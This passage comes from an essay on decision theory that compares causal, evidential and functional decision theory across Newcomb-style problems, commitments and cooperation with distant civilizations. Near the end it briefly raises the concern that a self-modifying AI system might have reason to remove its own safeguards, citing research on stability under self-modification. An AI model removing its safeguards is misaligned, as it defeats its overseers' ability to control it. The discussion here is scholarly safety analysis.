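Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents go wrong by imagining that they can break unbreakable correlations. They illustrate this with a version of the story about Death's appointment book. Death predicts perfectly where a woman will be tomorrow, and will meet her there. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus, where she is now, to Aleppo would cost her $1,000. Someone offers to sell her, for $1, a truly random coin whose result even Death can't predict. If she uses it to choose the city, she has a 50% chance of surviving.

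A CDT agent turns down the coin even though she knows she is certain to die without it. When she evaluates each city, she holds Death's location fixed, so at least one city always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival, and the coin seems to add nothing. Refusing it looks like a plain mistake, even to someone with no firm view about Newcomb's problem. The refusal comes from varying her own choice while holding the other party's fixed, which is also why a CDT agent refuses to cooperate with her distant twin.

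Functional decision theory avoids the mistake by varying the output of the agent's decision function wherever something computes or predicts it. Its advice about distant civilizations depends on when two agents count as computing the same function. Identical programs do, but nobody knows how to tell whether an agent and a civilization with its own evolutionary history do. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering such connections from observation and experiment one of the main open questions for their theory.

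Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One concerns the theory's central supposition, that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so we could conclude that a distant twin would cooperate if we did, and also that it would defect. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing something impossible that avoids this result.

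He also asks whether we can suppose that the function has a different output for one problem while holding its outputs for other problems fixed. If we can't, the theory might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in some other problem.

Schwarz illustrates where functional decision theory leads with a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. The theory therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a much better life. The man accepts a miserable life because of what his father did, much as a functional agent might foster art because of what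 a distant civilization is doing.

Schwarz's more basic complaint is that functional agents try to choose things that are not among their options. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody will ever learn of it. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". A causal theorist can likewise say that the distant civilization's generosity is not among the agent's options. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises.

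### What the agent would have committed itself to

Carlsmith also asks what you would have wanted yourself to commit to. In a well-known case, you are stranded in a desert without cash. A selfish driver who predicts people very accurately will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $10,000 there. Once you arrive, he can't make you pay. CDT and EDT agents would not pay, so he leaves them in the desert. While still in the desert, you would gladly strap on a bomb that would go off if you didn't pay. Carlsmith suggests that it would be better to learn to keep commitments without the bomb.

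He thinks the remaining dispute about this case may be largely verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays, and they disagree only about whether to call the payment rational. The dispute about distant civilizations is substantive, because a causal theorist doesn't agree that it is better to be someone who cooperates with them. At every point in its life, a CDT agent would want to have committed itself to keeping its resources. It would want something else only if it judged from a standpoint at which it could still influence both sides, or if it evaluated commitments by what they are evidence for, which causal theorists reject. Carlsmith finds it very unclear which standpoint an agent should use, and asks whether it should go back to its childhood or even to before its birth.

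Soares and Fallenstein complain that a CDT agent's choice about copies changes over time although its preferences stay the same. This doesn't happen with distant civilizations, because the agent refuses at every time. Schwarz also denies that such changes are always a fault. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The transparent box in Newcomb's problem is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if an excellent predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, you must bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. If you bet that she did, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that she didn't, you win $75 or lose $25. The totals are:

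| | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box, bet that she was right** | $125 | −$75 |
| **Take one box, bet that she was wrong** | $75 | $75 |
| **Take both, bet that she was right** | $25 | $25 |
| **Take both, bet that she was wrong** | $175 | −$25 |

When you bet, you are almost sure that the predictor was right, so you bet on that. But if you reverse both your choice of boxes and your bet, you get $50 more, whatever she predicted. Ahmed argues that this undermines the usual case for taking both boxes, which is that doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

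Schwarz replies that you control only your present choice, not the whole plan, and should treat your later choices as if another agent were making them. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would also have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. If you should view your own next choice this way, you should certainly view the choices of a civilization in another galaxy this way. A critic can answer that this view of your own next choice is hard to accept.

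### Theories that recommend breaking them

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit examined a similar charge against the self-interest theory. *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (2010) summarizes that theory as the view that people's strongest reasons always favour their own interests. In one of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens your family to make you open a safe, and you take a drug that makes you temporarily irrational. His threats no longer work on you, so he has no reason to carry them out. It is rational to take the drug even though you then act irrationally.

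Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to make themselves believe a different theory. He argued that such a theory can still be true. David Gauthier disagreed. He held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition to keep agreements, then it is rational to keep them, even when breaking one would be more beneficial. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, replied that a belief can be useful and still be false, and that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire.

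CDT is partly self-effacing in cases involving future copies and predictors, where a causal theorist can use Parfit's reply. The causal theorist doesn't need that reply for distant civilizations, because a disposition to cooperate with them is not worth acquiring by causal standards. So even if Gauthier's principle were right, it would support the refusal.

### Why aren't you rich?

Critics have long asked causal theorists why people who take one box end up richer if taking both is rational. Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows only that their position is consistent. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) says he accepted the answer for decades but now finds it "self-pitying".

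Agents can benefit from being irrational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes someone who rewards you whenever you honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. You might do well to acquire such beliefs, but that wouldn't make the arguments sound. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's problem is a fair test, because anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

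With distant agents, it is less clear who is richer. In the donation game, cooperators end up richer than defectors if the other players always match the agent. But if the others would make the same choices whoever the agent was, a defector gets $5 more than a cooperator. Critics make the first comparison, and causal theorists make the second. Schwarz points out more generally that how successful a decision theory is depends on how we measure success. We could compare only agents who face the same options, or we could also take into account that different kinds of agents tend to face different options.

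We can't decide between these comparisons by counting money, because they differ over whether to hold the other players' choices fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a related difficulty in defining a fair test. If someone punishes every agent that acts as a copy of a functional agent would, functional agents always lose and CDT agents may win. This test seems unfair, but they have no general method for turning it into an equivalent test for CDT agents.

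Schwarz also suggests getting cooperation by changing what agents care about. A CDT agent that cares as much about its twin's payoff as about its own cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma, whatever it expects the twin to do. It would help a distant civilization for the same reason if it could. But a CDT agent that doesn't already care about its twin's payoff has no reason to start caring when the twin is out of reach, because doing so would serve its present goals less well.

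### Whether evidential decision theory does better

An EDT agent cooperates with distant civilizations if the correlations are favourable, but Soares and Fallenstein note that EDT is also unstable under self-modification. An EDT agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes when they are transparent, but before looking it would commit to leaving the $1,000, because that commitment would be evidence that it will find the million. It would also commit in advance to not paying the researcher who writes to it about a possible scandal, although without that commitment it pays once the message arrives.

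Meacham discusses a betting example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox every time, because that pays more if it is going to win and costs less if it is going to lose. It can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing the predictor would do the same. (Carlsmith doubts that the example works. If you know which team you will back and whether you will win, you also know the result of the game, and this may make you change your bet.)

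A CDT agent's choices drift as things pass beyond its influence, while an EDT agent's choices drift as it learns things. An EDT agent that rewrites itself at time *t* therefore makes its successor choose by what its policy would have been evidence for at *t*. Such a successor treats distant agents quite differently from Son-of-CDT:

| Distant agent that reasons similarly | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent |
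|---|---|---|
| Its choice is unknown | Defects | Cooperates if the correlation is strong enough |
| The original agent knew its choice before the rewriting | Defects | Defects |
| The successor learns its choice later | Defects | Keeps to the policy chosen before, so it may still cooperate |

Meacham describes an evidential decision theory (EDT) agent that also can't gain from binding itself, because its initial beliefs already include what is in Newcomb's boxes. Nor does binding help a causal decision theory (CDT) agent if the predictor acted before the agent's birth. Meacham doesn't count this against EDT, because the EDT agent never expects taking one box to make it rich. A CDT agent does expect people who take one box to end up richer than it will, but it still takes both boxes.

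CDT and EDT agents who know little about distant civilizations would both keep treating them as they do now. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a functional decision theory agent would also keep its own rule, at least in fair problems. So we can't tell which agent treats distant civilizations correctly by checking whether it approves of its own rule. This kind of stability still matters because an AI system's safeguards are of little use if the system has reason to remove them. For that reason, Abram Demski studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself in *Understanding Trust*, and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

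### Causal theorists who take one box

Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He starts from a puzzle in which a scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. The scientist checks your intention with a brain scanner, and if you have it, you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention.

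Spohn answers by including the decision itself in the causal diagram. If you decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. Deciding to drink is then the best choice by ordinary causal reasoning. He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If you were committed to taking one box all along, that commitment influenced the predictor and also causes you to take one box now. Spohn concedes that it sounds strange to have been committed without having thought about it, but he points out that people often discover on reflection that they had already made up their minds.

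This solution requires a causal path from the agent's decision to the prediction, and no such path leads to a distant civilization. At most, something in the remote past influenced both the agent's decision and the civilization's. Spohn considers a diagram of this kind for Newcomb's problem and agrees that taking both boxes is then rational. An agent knows its own state of mind when it decides, so its act gives it no further evidence about whatever shaped that state of mind. By the same reasoning, Spohn's agent would take one box but still refuse to cooperate with distant civilizations. (In other work, Spohn proposed a kind of equilibrium that allows cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, so a fuller version of his theory might go further.)

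So not every agent that follows a theory called causal will take both boxes. Many versions of CDT tell an agent to consider what would happen if it chose each act. Schwarz points out that if Yudkowsky and Soares were right that the prediction would be different if the agent chose differently, their theory would be a special case of CDT in this sense. An agent that accepted their view could help its distant twin and still follow a causal theory. The claim that CDT agents refuse is true of agents that hold fixed everything their acts do not cause.
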